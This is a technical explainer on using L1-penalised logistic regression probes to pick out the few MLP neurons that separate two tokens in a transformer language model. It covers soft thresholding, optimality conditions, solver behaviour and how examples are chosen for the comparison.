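# L1-regularised probes for finding the neurons that separate two tokens in a language model

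## Neurons, tokens and linear probes

An L1-regularised probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a language model. The model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. For each piece it processes, thousands of internal units called neurons each output a number. The probe learns to predict a label from those numbers, under a penalty that pushes most of its coefficients to exactly zero. The neurons with nonzero coefficients may represent the property that the label marks.

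When the label is one of two tokens, A or B, the task is to find a few neurons whose activations distinguish examples of A from examples of B. The set should be small because a person can inspect ten neurons by hand, or switch them off one at a time and watch the output change, but can't practically do this with a list of 16,000 weights. An "example of token A" can mean a position where the model has just read A, or the position before it, where the model has to predict A. The algebra is the same in both cases, though the neurons may well differ.

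### From text to activations

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Spacing and capitals affect how text is split into tokens. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. So "token A" has to mean one exact entry in the model's vocabulary, rather than every form of a word.

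The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

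Write $h$ for the residual stream at one position as it enters an MLP layer. The layer computes

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\big), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ maps it into a wider space, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is GeLU, a smooth approximation of the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ then maps the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of $a$ are the activations, and neuron $j$ is the $j$-th entry.

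The probe uses the values after the nonlinearity $\sigma$ because they reach the residual stream through only a linear map. The rest of the network can therefore compute a weighted sum of these activations more easily than a weighted sum of the values before $\sigma$.

Many newer models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen, have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's output is the product $\sigma(g_j)\,u_j$ of two separately computed numbers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this product as the neuron's activation and, because it can be positive or negative, separates the positive values from the negative ones.

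An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, including in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model has a stream of 512 dimensions and 6 layers of 2,048 neurons, for a total of 12,288 neurons. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, for a total of 524,288.

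### Why single neurons are candidates at all

A list of neurons is only interesting if the neuron axes are special, because one can write the same vector in many coordinate systems. A direction that lies along a single axis in one system can be a combination of hundreds of axes in another.

The axes of the residual stream are, in theory, arbitrary. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. If we replace the stream's vector $h$ by $Rh$ throughout, for any rotation $R$, and absorb $R$ or its inverse into those matrices, the model behaves exactly as before, apart from some complications with normalisation. Every coordinate of the stream, however, now means something else.

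The same trick fails inside the MLP layer, because rotating and then applying $\sigma$ gives a different result from applying $\sigma$ and then rotating. For example, if $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and two neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, applying $\sigma$ gives $(1, 0)$, and rotating that by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating the inputs first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which $\sigma$ leaves unchanged. The architecture therefore distinguishes the neuron axes from other axes, and researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

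*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that, in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates showed extreme values. The rotation argument predicts no such coordinates. Models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so transformers evidently do not need the effect. The paper provisionally attributes it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. A probe on residual-stream coordinates is therefore not absurd, but the architecture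 gives no reason to expect the few coordinates it selects to mean much.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called it a minimal condition for asking whether they do, and thought that neurons that match single features were rare in large language models. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this alignment in the early layers of Pythia 1B and found that the best single neurons were better at recognising compound words than the best single directions in randomly mixed versions of the same activations.

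In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to reconstruct activations from a few active units in a large set. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a benchmark of subject-verb agreement. The benchmark tests grammar rather than the separation of two tokens, but the result makes neurons a reasonable place to start, and they are already part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained.

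### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early layer of Pythia 70M fires both on "prime factors" and on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant"). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a person would recognise. At most $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other in $d$ dimensions, so the features share neurons, and when one is present, others appear faintly present too. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues argue that word sequences suit superposition especially well, since two different sequences cannot end at the same position. Two different tokens cannot occupy the same position either,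 which gives some reason to expect token-specific information to share neurons too.

One can show that a neuron is polysemantic by studying that neuron alone, but showing superposition requires counting the features in the whole layer. A layer with as many features as neurons, whose features lie at an angle to the neuron axes, would have polysemantic neurons but no superposition. For a two-token comparison, the practical worry is that a neuron can separate A from B perfectly and also respond to hundreds of things that appear in neither set of examples.

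### The probe as a logistic regression

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum, and for two classes the standard choice is logistic regression:

$$p(a) = P(\text{A} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ has one coefficient per neuron, and $b$ is a constant. The formula can be rearranged to show that the logarithm of the odds is linear in the activations, $\log \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot a + b$. If $w_j = 0.7$, increasing the activation of neuron $j$ by one unit roughly doubles the odds that the token is A, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. If $w_j$ is negative, increasing the activation makes B more likely.

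Probes for many labels have one weight vector $\theta_l$ for each label $l$. With two labels, the probability depends only on the difference $\theta_{\text{A}} - \theta_{\text{B}}$, so one coefficient per neuron is enough.

To fit the probe, one collects $n$ examples with activations $a_i$ and labels $y_i$ (1 for A, 0 for B) and minimises the average logistic loss, where $p_i$ stands for $p(a_i)$:

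$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

The loss is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct token.

### Why an ordinary fit does not give a short list

It would be convenient if one could minimise $L$, look at the coefficients, and find a handful that are large and the rest at zero. This is not what happens, and the first step of the fit already shows why. Start at $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ with equally many examples of each token. Every $p_i$ is then one half, and the slope of the loss along coefficient $j$ is

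$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,a_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\bar a_j^{\text{A}} - \bar a_j^{\text{B}}\big),$$

where $\bar a_j^{\text{A}}$ and $\bar a_j^{\text{B}}$ are the neuron's average activations on the two tokens. In a finite sample these averages are almost never exactly equal. One step of gradient descent therefore gives nearly every neuron in the layer a non-zero coefficient, and nothing in the loss rewards sending any of them back to zero. Neurons that carry the same signal also share the weight. If fifty had identical activations, gradient descent would give each of them the same coefficient, and each might look unimportant although any one could do the job.

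The other problem is the number of neurons. In the activation matrix $X$, each row is an example and each column is a neuron. If there are no more examples than neurons, and the rows are linearly independent, then $Xw = t$ has a solution for every target vector $t$. A linear probe can therefore separate the tokens perfectly, with $t_i = +1$ for token A and $-1$ for token B, but it can fit randomly assigned labels just as well. A hypothetical dataset with 500 examples of each token would give 1,000 equations in 2,048 unknowns for a layer of Pythia 70M, and the exact solutions would fill a space of 1,048 dimensions. In a layer of Pythia 6.9B, a probe could still fit any labels exactly with 16,000 linearly independent examples.

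The loss is also a poor way to choose among these solutions. If $w$ separates the examples, multiplying it by any number greater than 1 lowers the loss. No finite $w$ minimises it, so the size of the coefficients depends on when the optimiser stops.

Testing on held-out examples catches the coin-flip probe, whose accuracy drops to chance. It is less useful for choosing among probes that work, because telling two tokens apart is often easy. The first MLP layer in Pythia is an extreme case. Its input depends only on the current token, so every example in which the model has just read A produces the same activation vector. Any neuron whose value differs between A and B therefore separates them perfectly, and high accuracy in this layer doesn't single out any particular neuron.

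Gurnee and colleagues had a related problem when they probed for prefixes and suffixes. Probes on many neurons were fairly accurate, but no small set of neurons did well. They suspected that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons for information that is already in the token's embedding. Token identity is in the embedding too, so a probe that separates two tokens using all the neurons is not evidence that a small set of neurons can do the same.

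The L1 penalty is a substitute for searching directly for the best small subset of neurons, and it takes less computation. There are about $3 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose five neurons out of 2,048, and the general search problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss. This term has a sharp corner at zero, which lets coefficients settle at exactly zero.

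### Where the method comes from

Geophysicists used the L1 penalty in the 1980s, and the statistician Robert Tibshirani independently arrived at it and popularised it in 1996 as the lasso, which fits a regression and chooses its variables at once. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied it to neurons in translation and language models. They fitted logistic regressions with an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a squared (L2) penalty, and ranked neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo. Both studies use "neuron" for any dimension of an internal representation, which is broader than the MLP neurons defined above. Gurnee and colleagues studied MLP neurons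 in that narrower sense, using k-sparse probes, which have at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. One of their ways of choosing the $k$ neurons was to fit an L1-penalised logistic regression and keep those with the largest coefficients.

Recent work still combines these parts in different ways. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses an L1 probe to select dimensions from the concatenated hidden states of all layers, rather than from MLP activations, and then refits on those dimensions with an L2 penalty. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* selects MLP neurons by the difference between class means and applies the L1 penalty only afterwards.

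No single paper seems to have introduced the two-token comparison. It combines Tibshirani's L1 penalty with ranking neurons by a probe's weights and restricting the probe's input to MLP activations. Evidence on how well the combination works has to come from related studies, which mostly probed for grammar, topic or facts about people, and rarely compared one token with another.

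## How an L1 penalty sets coefficients to zero

An L1-regularised probe minimises the average logistic loss plus a cost for the size of its coefficients:

$$F(w, b) = L(w, b) + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the amount added to the loss for each unit of a coefficient's absolute value. At $\lambda = 0$ the probe is the ordinary one, and at a large enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero. The intercept $b$ has no penalty, because it only adjusts for how common token A is among the examples and adds no neuron to the list.

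The penalty also keeps the coefficients bounded when the examples are separable, where the loss alone would keep falling as the coefficients grew. The objective equals $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, so its minimum is no higher than that. Since the loss is never negative, the penalty term at the minimum is also at most $\log 2$, and the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most $(\log 2)/\lambda$.

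Software often puts the adjustable number in front of the loss instead of the penalty. LIBLINEAR, a widely used library for linear classifiers, calls this number $C$. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (Raff and Holt, 2026) gives the conversion as $C = 1/(\lambda n)$, so a large $C$ means a weak penalty. With 1,000 examples, $\lambda = 0.1$ corresponds to $C = 0.01$. LIBLINEAR also penalises the intercept by default, which differs slightly from the objective above.

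### Soft thresholding

It is easiest to see where the zeros come from with a single coefficient. Replace the logistic loss with a parabola whose lowest point is at $z$, the value that the data alone would give, and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - z)^2 + \lambda |w|.$$

If the minimum lies at a positive $w$, the slope $w - z + \lambda$ must be zero there. This gives $w = z - \lambda$, which is positive only if $z > \lambda$. In the same way, a negative minimum lies at $w = z + \lambda$ and requires $z < -\lambda$. When $z$ is between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ neither is possible, and the minimum is at exactly zero. One formula covers all the cases:

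$$w^* = \operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max(|z| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

This operation is called soft thresholding. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a core component of many methods for sparse estimation. A ridge penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, gives $w^* = z/(1+\lambda)$ instead. The table below shows $w^*$ for three values of $z$ with $\lambda = 0.2$. The elastic net column uses both penalties, each with strength 0.2.

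| $z$ | L1 | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.583 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0 |

L1 applies a soft threshold, which subtracts 0.2 from the absolute value of each coefficient and stops at zero. Ridge divides each coefficient by 1.2, which shrinks −0.1 but doesn't make it zero. The elastic net applies the soft threshold and then divides by 1.2, so in this example it sets the same coefficient to zero as L1 and makes the others smaller.

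L1 also distorts the coefficients that it keeps. The ratio of the first two values of $z$ is 3 to 1 before soft thresholding and 7 to 1 after it. The size of an L1 coefficient is therefore a rough guide to how much the probe would rely on that neuron without the penalty. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients would not shrink the ones it keeps, but it would require the search over subsets that the L1 penalty was meant to avoid.

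### Slopes at zero

The ridge and L1 penalties behave differently because their slopes differ near zero. The ridge penalty has slope $\lambda w$, which shrinks to zero as $w$ does, so a small move away from zero adds almost nothing to the penalty. The L1 penalty has slope $\lambda$ for positive $w$ and $-\lambda$ for negative $w$, however close $w$ is to zero.

If $z = -0.1$, moving $w$ from 0 to −0.01 lowers the parabola from 0.005 to 0.00405, a reduction of 0.00095. The ridge penalty for this move is 0.00001, so the total of parabola and penalty falls. The L1 penalty is 0.002, about twice the reduction, so the total is lower with $w$ at zero.

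The function $|w|$ has no single slope at zero, but it does have subgradients there. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. For $|w|$ at zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. A point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is one of the function's subgradients there. In the one-coefficient problem, the parabola has slope $-z$ at $w = 0$, and the L1 penalty's subgradients range from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$. One of them cancels the parabola's slope whenever $z$ is between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, inclusive, so the minimum is at $w = 0$ for every $z$ in that interval. With a ridge penalty, the coefficient is zero only when $z = 0$.

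### The diamond and the circle

Textbooks usually explain the same effect with a picture of the constrained problem, which minimises the loss under a limit $\sum_j |w_j| \le \mu$ instead of adding a penalty. Bach and colleagues explain that the two problems give the same set of solutions as $\lambda$ and $\mu$ vary, although no direct formula converts one number into the other.

With two coefficients, the points that satisfy the L1 limit form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, while a ridge limit gives a circle. The contours of the loss form rings around its unpenalised minimum. When that minimum lies outside the diamond or circle, the solution is the point where the smallest ring that reaches the shape touches it. If that point is a corner of the diamond, one coefficient is exactly zero.

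The solution is likely to be at a corner because each corner is the best point for a range of loss functions. The corner on the first axis is the solution whenever the direction in which the loss falls fastest at that corner is within 45 degrees of the axis. Each point on the circle is the solution for only one such direction.

An L1 probe's solution depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the activations leaves the circle unchanged, so a ridge probe makes the same predictions in any rotated coordinate system. The diamond's corners stay on whichever axes are used, so an L1 probe trained on neuron activations tends towards solutions that line up with neurons. This is useful only if the neuron axes are meaningful.

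A ring can also touch the diamond along a flat edge, in which case both coefficients are non-zero, so L1 does not guarantee zeros at every $\lambda$. The drawing also shows only two coefficients. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a solution with ten non-zero coefficients lies on a nine-dimensional face of the diamond's 2,048-dimensional counterpart. We can't tell from the drawing which neurons will keep non-zero coefficients, so we need to return to the slopes.

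### The condition for a neuron to stay out

For the logistic probe, the slope of the loss along coefficient $j$ is $g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,a_{ij}$, as before. This is the average of error times activation, where the probe's error on example $i$ is $p_i - y_i$. The error is negative when the example is token A, because the predicted probability of A is below 1, and positive when the example is token B, because that probability is above 0.

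The argument about slopes carries over one coefficient at a time. At the minimum of $F$, every neuron satisfies

$$|g_j| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } w_j = 0, \qquad g_j = -\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j) \ \text{ if } w_j \neq 0.$$

A neuron's coefficient stays at zero as long as using the neuron would lower the loss more slowly than it would raise the penalty. Bach and colleagues derive the general form of this condition, and *A Safe Screening Rule for Sparse Logistic Regression* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) gives it for exactly this objective, with the average logistic loss and an unpenalised intercept. Because $F$ is convex, if all the neurons meet the condition at once and the intercept is at its best value, no other choice of coefficients gives a lower $F$.

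Since the intercept is not penalised, the probe's errors average to zero at the minimum, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations leaves $g_j$ unchanged. The value of $g_j$ depends on how the neuron's activation varies with the errors across examples, and high activation on every example does not by itself make it larger.

The equality for selected neurons means that increasing the size of any selected neuron's coefficient would still reduce the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$. The penalty therefore stops the probe short of the best fit, so an L1 probe tends to give less confident probabilities than an unpenalised probe on the same neurons.

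### The first neuron to enter

Suppose that $\lambda$ is so large that all the coefficients are zero. The probe then predicts the same probability for every example, and the best intercept makes this probability equal to $\pi$, the share of token A. The error is $\pi - 1$ on every A and $\pi$ on every B. Examples of A make up a share $\pi$ of the data and examples of B a share $1 - \pi$, so

$$g_j = \pi(\pi - 1)\,\bar a_j^{\text{A}} + (1-\pi)\pi\,\bar a_j^{\text{B}} = -\pi(1-\pi)\big(\bar a_j^{\text{A}} - \bar a_j^{\text{B}}\big).$$

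In size, this is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two tokens. With balanced classes the factor is ¼, the same ¼ that appeared in the first step of the unpenalised fit. All the coefficients stay at zero as long as $\lambda$ is at least

$$\lambda_{\max} = \pi(1-\pi)\,\max_j \big|\bar a_j^{\text{A}} - \bar a_j^{\text{B}}\big|.$$

Wang and colleagues state this threshold in a different notation, but the mean difference can be derived from it by arithmetic. In an invented example, three neurons have mean differences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and there are equally many examples of each token. The sizes of $g_j$ are then 0.2, 0.125 and 0.025. At $\lambda = 0.2$ or above, the probe selects no neurons, and just below 0.2 it selects only the first.

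If only one example in ten were token A, the factor would be 0.09 and the first neuron would enter at $\lambda = 0.072$. So the same $\lambda$ can select no neurons on one dataset and many on another, even if the neurons behave identically.

This result means that the first neuron an L1 probe selects is also the top neuron in the much simpler ranking by class means in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, provided that both methods use the same activations. That neuron may not be the one that separates the tokens best. Unless the activations are rescaled first, the probe selects a neuron that averages 4 on A and 3 on B, with large variation around both averages, before one that always outputs 0.5 on A and 0 on B. The choice of whether to rescale belongs with the choice of $\lambda$.

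### Why later neurons depend on earlier ones

Once the first neuron has a nonzero coefficient, the errors $p_i - y_i$ are no longer the same for every example of a token. They shrink for examples that the first neuron classifies correctly and remain large for the others. The next neuron to get a nonzero coefficient is the one whose activation best matches the remaining errors, and it can rank far down the list by mean difference.

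Some data for the three invented neurons will show how far. There are 100 examples of A and 100 of B. Each neuron outputs either 1 or 0, and all three output 0 on every example of B.

- Neuron 1 outputs 1 on 80 of the A examples.
- Neuron 2 outputs 1 on 50 of those same 80.
- Neuron 3 outputs 1 on 10 of the 20 A examples that neuron 1 misses.

The mean differences are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, as before. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the solution is $w_1 = 1.79$ and $b = -0.69$, and the other coefficients are zero. The probe gives a probability of 0.75 to each example where neuron 1 is active and 0.33 to the others.

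We can check this against the condition. Neuron 1 is active on 80 examples with an error of −0.25 each, so the total divided by 200 has magnitude 0.1, which equals $\lambda$. Neuron 2 is active on 50 examples with the same error, which gives 0.0625. Neuron 3 is active on only 10 examples, with a larger error of −0.67 each, which gives 0.033. Both values are below $\lambda$, so the coefficients of neurons 2 and 3 stay at zero.

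Neuron 2 never enters at any positive $\lambda$. It is active only on examples where neuron 1 is also active, so its $g_j$ is always 50/80 of neuron 1's. The condition holds neuron 1's $g_j$ at $\lambda$, so neuron 2's is $0.625\lambda$, which is too small for it to enter. Neuron 3 starts with a fifth of neuron 2's mean difference, but it is active on examples that the probe still gets wrong. As $\lambda$ falls, the size of neuron 3's $g_j$ grows from 0.025 to 0.038, and the neuron enters when this size equals $\lambda$, at $\lambda \approx 0.038$.

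A zero coefficient therefore means that a neuron would not improve the probe enough to outweigh the penalty, given the neurons already in it. The neuron may still carry information about the tokens. Neuron 2 has a zero coefficient even though, on its own, it separates the tokens far better than neuron 3 does. Real neurons overlap in more complicated ways, and a later section covers the problems that correlated neurons cause.

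### How a solver reaches exact zeros

The condition tells us how to recognise the minimum but not how to find it. With the logistic loss there is no closed formula, so software has to approach the solution in steps. Proximal gradient descent is one of the simplest methods that produce exact zeros, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the predicted probabilities $p_i$ and the slopes $g_j$ of the logistic loss, ignoring the penalty.
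2. Take an ordinary gradient step with step size $\eta$, which moves each coefficient to $z_j = w_j - \eta g_j$, and do the same for the intercept.
3. Apply soft thresholding with threshold $\eta\lambda$ to each $z_j$, but leave the intercept as it is.

The third step comes from the one-coefficient problem. At each iteration, the method approximates the loss around the current point with a quadratic in which the coefficients do not interact, so adding the L1 penalty gives a separate soft-thresholding problem for each neuron. The step size $\eta$ has to be small enough that the quadratic curves at least as much as the true loss. For the three invented neurons, $\eta = 1$ is small enough.

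The coefficients start at zero, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The first gradient step gives 0.2, 0.125 and 0.025, and thresholding at 0.1 turns these into 0.1, 0.025 and 0. Neuron 2's coefficient is now non-zero, although it is zero in the final solution. The second step gives 0.188, 0.042 and 0. Neuron 2's coefficient rises to about 0.064 at step 6. By then the probe assigns a probability above 0.6 to the examples on which neuron 2 is active, so the size of that neuron's $g_j$ has dropped below 0.1 and its coefficient starts to shrink. At step 15 the gradient step leaves the coefficient at 0.097, which is below the threshold, so it becomes exactly zero and stays there.

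Stopping at step 10 would have put the wrong neuron on the list. Checking the condition at the end of a fit is therefore safer than assuming the solver has converged, and it takes one pass over the data.

Coordinate descent, the other common approach, changes one coefficient at a time while holding the rest fixed. With a squared loss, each update soft-thresholds the coefficient's best unpenalised value. For the logistic loss, Bach and colleagues describe a version that approximates the loss by a parabola along the chosen coefficient, applies the soft threshold, and then checks how much of the proposed move lowers the objective. Coordinate descent can get stuck on functions with sharp edges, but it works here because each term of the L1 penalty involves only one coefficient.

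A solver can save computation by leaving most neurons out of the fit. Working-set methods fit the probe on a few neurons, compute $g_j$ for all the others, and add some of those whose $g_j$ exceeds $\lambda$. They repeat these steps until no excluded neuron exceeds $\lambda$. In the invented example at $\lambda = 0.1$, a working set containing only neuron 1 is enough. Screening rules discard neurons before the fit. Wang and colleagues proposed a rule that removes only neurons whose coefficients are guaranteed to be zero, and reported that it generally made the fit about ten times as efficient. One of their datasets had 132 patients and 15,154 features, roughly the same shape as the data for a probe with few examples on a wide MLP layer.

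Raff and Holt compared LIBLINEAR, which uses coordinate descent, with several newer solvers and found that it was still the fastest and most well-rounded. They focused on datasets with millions of features, and the newer solvers failed completely on some of them. A probe on one MLP layer has a few thousand features, or perhaps 16,000, so speed should rarely decide the choice of solver. Whether the solver sets coefficients to exactly zero matters more.

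### The path as λ falls

Solvers usually fit the probe at a series of $\lambda$ values. They start at $\lambda_{\max}$, where every neuron's coefficient is known to be zero, then lower $\lambda$ in small steps, starting each fit from the previous solution. The sequence of solutions is called the regularisation path. For example, the R package glmnet uses 100 values of $\lambda$ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* describes. If those values span a factor of 100, each one is about 95% of the one before.

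For the three invented neurons the path looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 4.58 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 0.01 | 5.59 | 0 | 3.31 |

The order in which neurons enter the probe as the penalty weakens is more informative than any single row. Neuron 1 is in the probe over most of the range of penalties, while neuron 3 appears only when the penalty is weak. At $\lambda = 0.01$ their coefficients look fairly similar in size, although neuron 1 is active on eight times as many examples.

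With a squared loss, the coefficients change linearly with the penalty strength between the points where a neuron enters or leaves the probe, so a solver can jump from one such point to the next. With a logistic loss, the coefficients follow curves between these points, so software computes them on a grid of penalty strengths and may miss the exact value at which a neuron enters. Two neurons that enter between neighbouring grid values will appear to enter together.

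A neuron's coefficient can also return to zero as $\lambda$ decreases. For example, a neuron may enter early because it stands in for two others, then drop out once both of them have entered. Bach and colleagues report that this is rare in practice for the squared loss, but when it happens, the list at a small $\lambda$ can lack neurons that were on the list at a larger one. This is also why a lower penalty usually, but not always, gives a longer list.

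*Strong rules for discarding predictors in lasso-type problems* (2010) reduces computation along the path by using the slopes at one value of $\lambda$ to predict which coefficients will stay at zero at the next. When the penalty decreases from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda$, the rule skips every neuron with $|g_j| < 2\lambda - \lambda_0$. Going from 0.2 to 0.15 in the invented example, the cut-off is 0.1, so the solver would skip neuron 3 and keep neuron 2. The rule can occasionally discard a neuron that belongs in the solution, so the solver should check the condition for the skipped neurons afterwards.

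### Why ordinary gradient training leaves small weights

A probe written as a one-layer network in PyTorch, with $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ added to the loss, has the right objective, but training it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam almost never produces exact zeros. This training amounts to subgradient descent, and Bach and colleagues note that its solutions "are usually not sparse". Raff and Holt also say that SGD and Adam do not work well in practice on L1 problems.

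Under gradient descent with automatic differentiation, a weight steps over zero instead of stopping there, because the slope used for the penalty, $\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j)$, has the same size however small the weight is. For neuron 2 at $\lambda = 0.1$, with the other coefficients at their final values and a learning rate of 0.01, the loss pulls the weight up with a slope of 0.0625. While the weight is positive, the penalty pulls it down with a slope of 0.1, so it falls by 0.000375 per step. Once it crosses zero, the penalty pulls it up too, and it jumps by 0.001625. The weight keeps drifting down and jumping up until training ends.

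Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, analyses this behaviour and shows that a larger penalty can leave weights with a larger L1 norm. In the simplest case, the loss is the penalty alone, and each step moves the weight by the learning rate times $\lambda$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the width of the band in which the weight bounces around zero. Lowering the learning rate narrows the band, but the weight would still reach exactly zero only by chance.

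Adam changes the size of the jumps but doesn't remove them. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so the jumps depend mainly on the learning rate and much less on $\lambda$. Kumar proves that RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and gradient descent with momentum behave differently from plain gradient descent on such problems. Two optimisers may therefore leave different patterns of small weights.

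Starting a weight at zero does not help either. When $w_j = 0$, the sign function returns 0, so the penalty disappears from the gradient and any non-zero slope of the loss moves the weight. Raff and Holt instead use the smallest subgradient of the whole objective, which keeps a weight at zero whenever the slope of the loss satisfies $|g_j| \le \lambda$. In the first step of the invented example, neuron 3 has a slope of 0.025 against a penalty of 0.1, so the smallest subgradient leaves its weight at zero, while the sign version moves it. Raff and Holt's solver also sets weights to zero when the slope of the loss is too small to offset the penalty.

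Another remedy keeps the ordinary optimiser and changes the parameters. *spred* (2022) writes each weight as a product $w_j = u_j v_j$ and puts a smooth squared penalty on both factors. For a fixed product, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(u_j^2 + v_j^2)$ is smallest when the factors have equal size, and its value is then $\lambda |w_j|$, so the new objective has the same minimum as the L1 objective. The paper shows that the change adds no bad local minima, and the L1 logistic objective has none because it is convex, so the new objective has none either. Near zero, with a small enough learning rate, the factors of an unneeded weight shrink by a roughly constant proportion per step. The weight may never reach exactly zero, but it soon becomes far smaller than any useful weight.

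Without such a remedy, non-zero weights no longer identify the selected neurons, so one has to apply a cut-off or rank the neurons by absolute weight. Ranking, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their elastic-net probes, does not require exact zeros, but one must choose how many neurons to keep, which the L1 penalty would otherwise have determined. Small weights can also add up. Two thousand irrelevant neurons with an average absolute weight of 0.0005 have a total of 1.0, more than half of neuron 1's 1.79 in the example above, and cutting a probe down to its top ten neurons can noticeably change its predictions.

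With plain gradient descent on the full dataset, an unneeded weight bounces within twice the learning rate times $\lambda$ of zero, so a cut-off should be at least that high. However, a small but real coefficient may also fall below the cut-off. It is safer to start from the trained weights and run a few hundred proximal gradient steps, which give exact zeros without a cut-off, and then check $|g_j|$ against $\lambda$.

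## Choosing examples for a comparison of two tokens

An L1 probe selects neurons that separate two sets of examples, whatever makes the sets differ. If most examples of token A come from court rulings and most examples of token B come from recipes, a neuron that responds to legal language will separate them well, even if it has nothing to do with either token. Changing the penalty or solver does not correct this, so what the selected neurons represent depends on how one collects the examples.

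### Reading, prediction and context

The question "which neurons separate A from B?" has at least three meanings, and each needs its own dataset.

| Comparison | Where to record activations | Label | What a selected neuron may respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | At the token itself | The model has just read A or B | The token's identity, or the text that usually comes before it |
| Prediction | At the token before it | The next token is A or B | Evidence about what comes next |
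| Context | At a token that is the same in every example | The token appears in one context or the other | The context, or the combination of context and token |

In the sentence "he fried an egg", a reading comparison records activations at " an", and a prediction comparison records them at " fried", before the model has seen " an". The two comparisons can select neurons with opposite effects. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied models from Meta's OPT family with up to 66 billion parameters and found neurons that fire only on particular tokens. For over 80% of these neurons, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream points away from the tokens that trigger it. One neuron that fires on " school" and its variants makes " district" more likely as the next token and " school" less likely. A reading comparison could select this neuron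 and mislead someone who wants to know why a model predicts " school".

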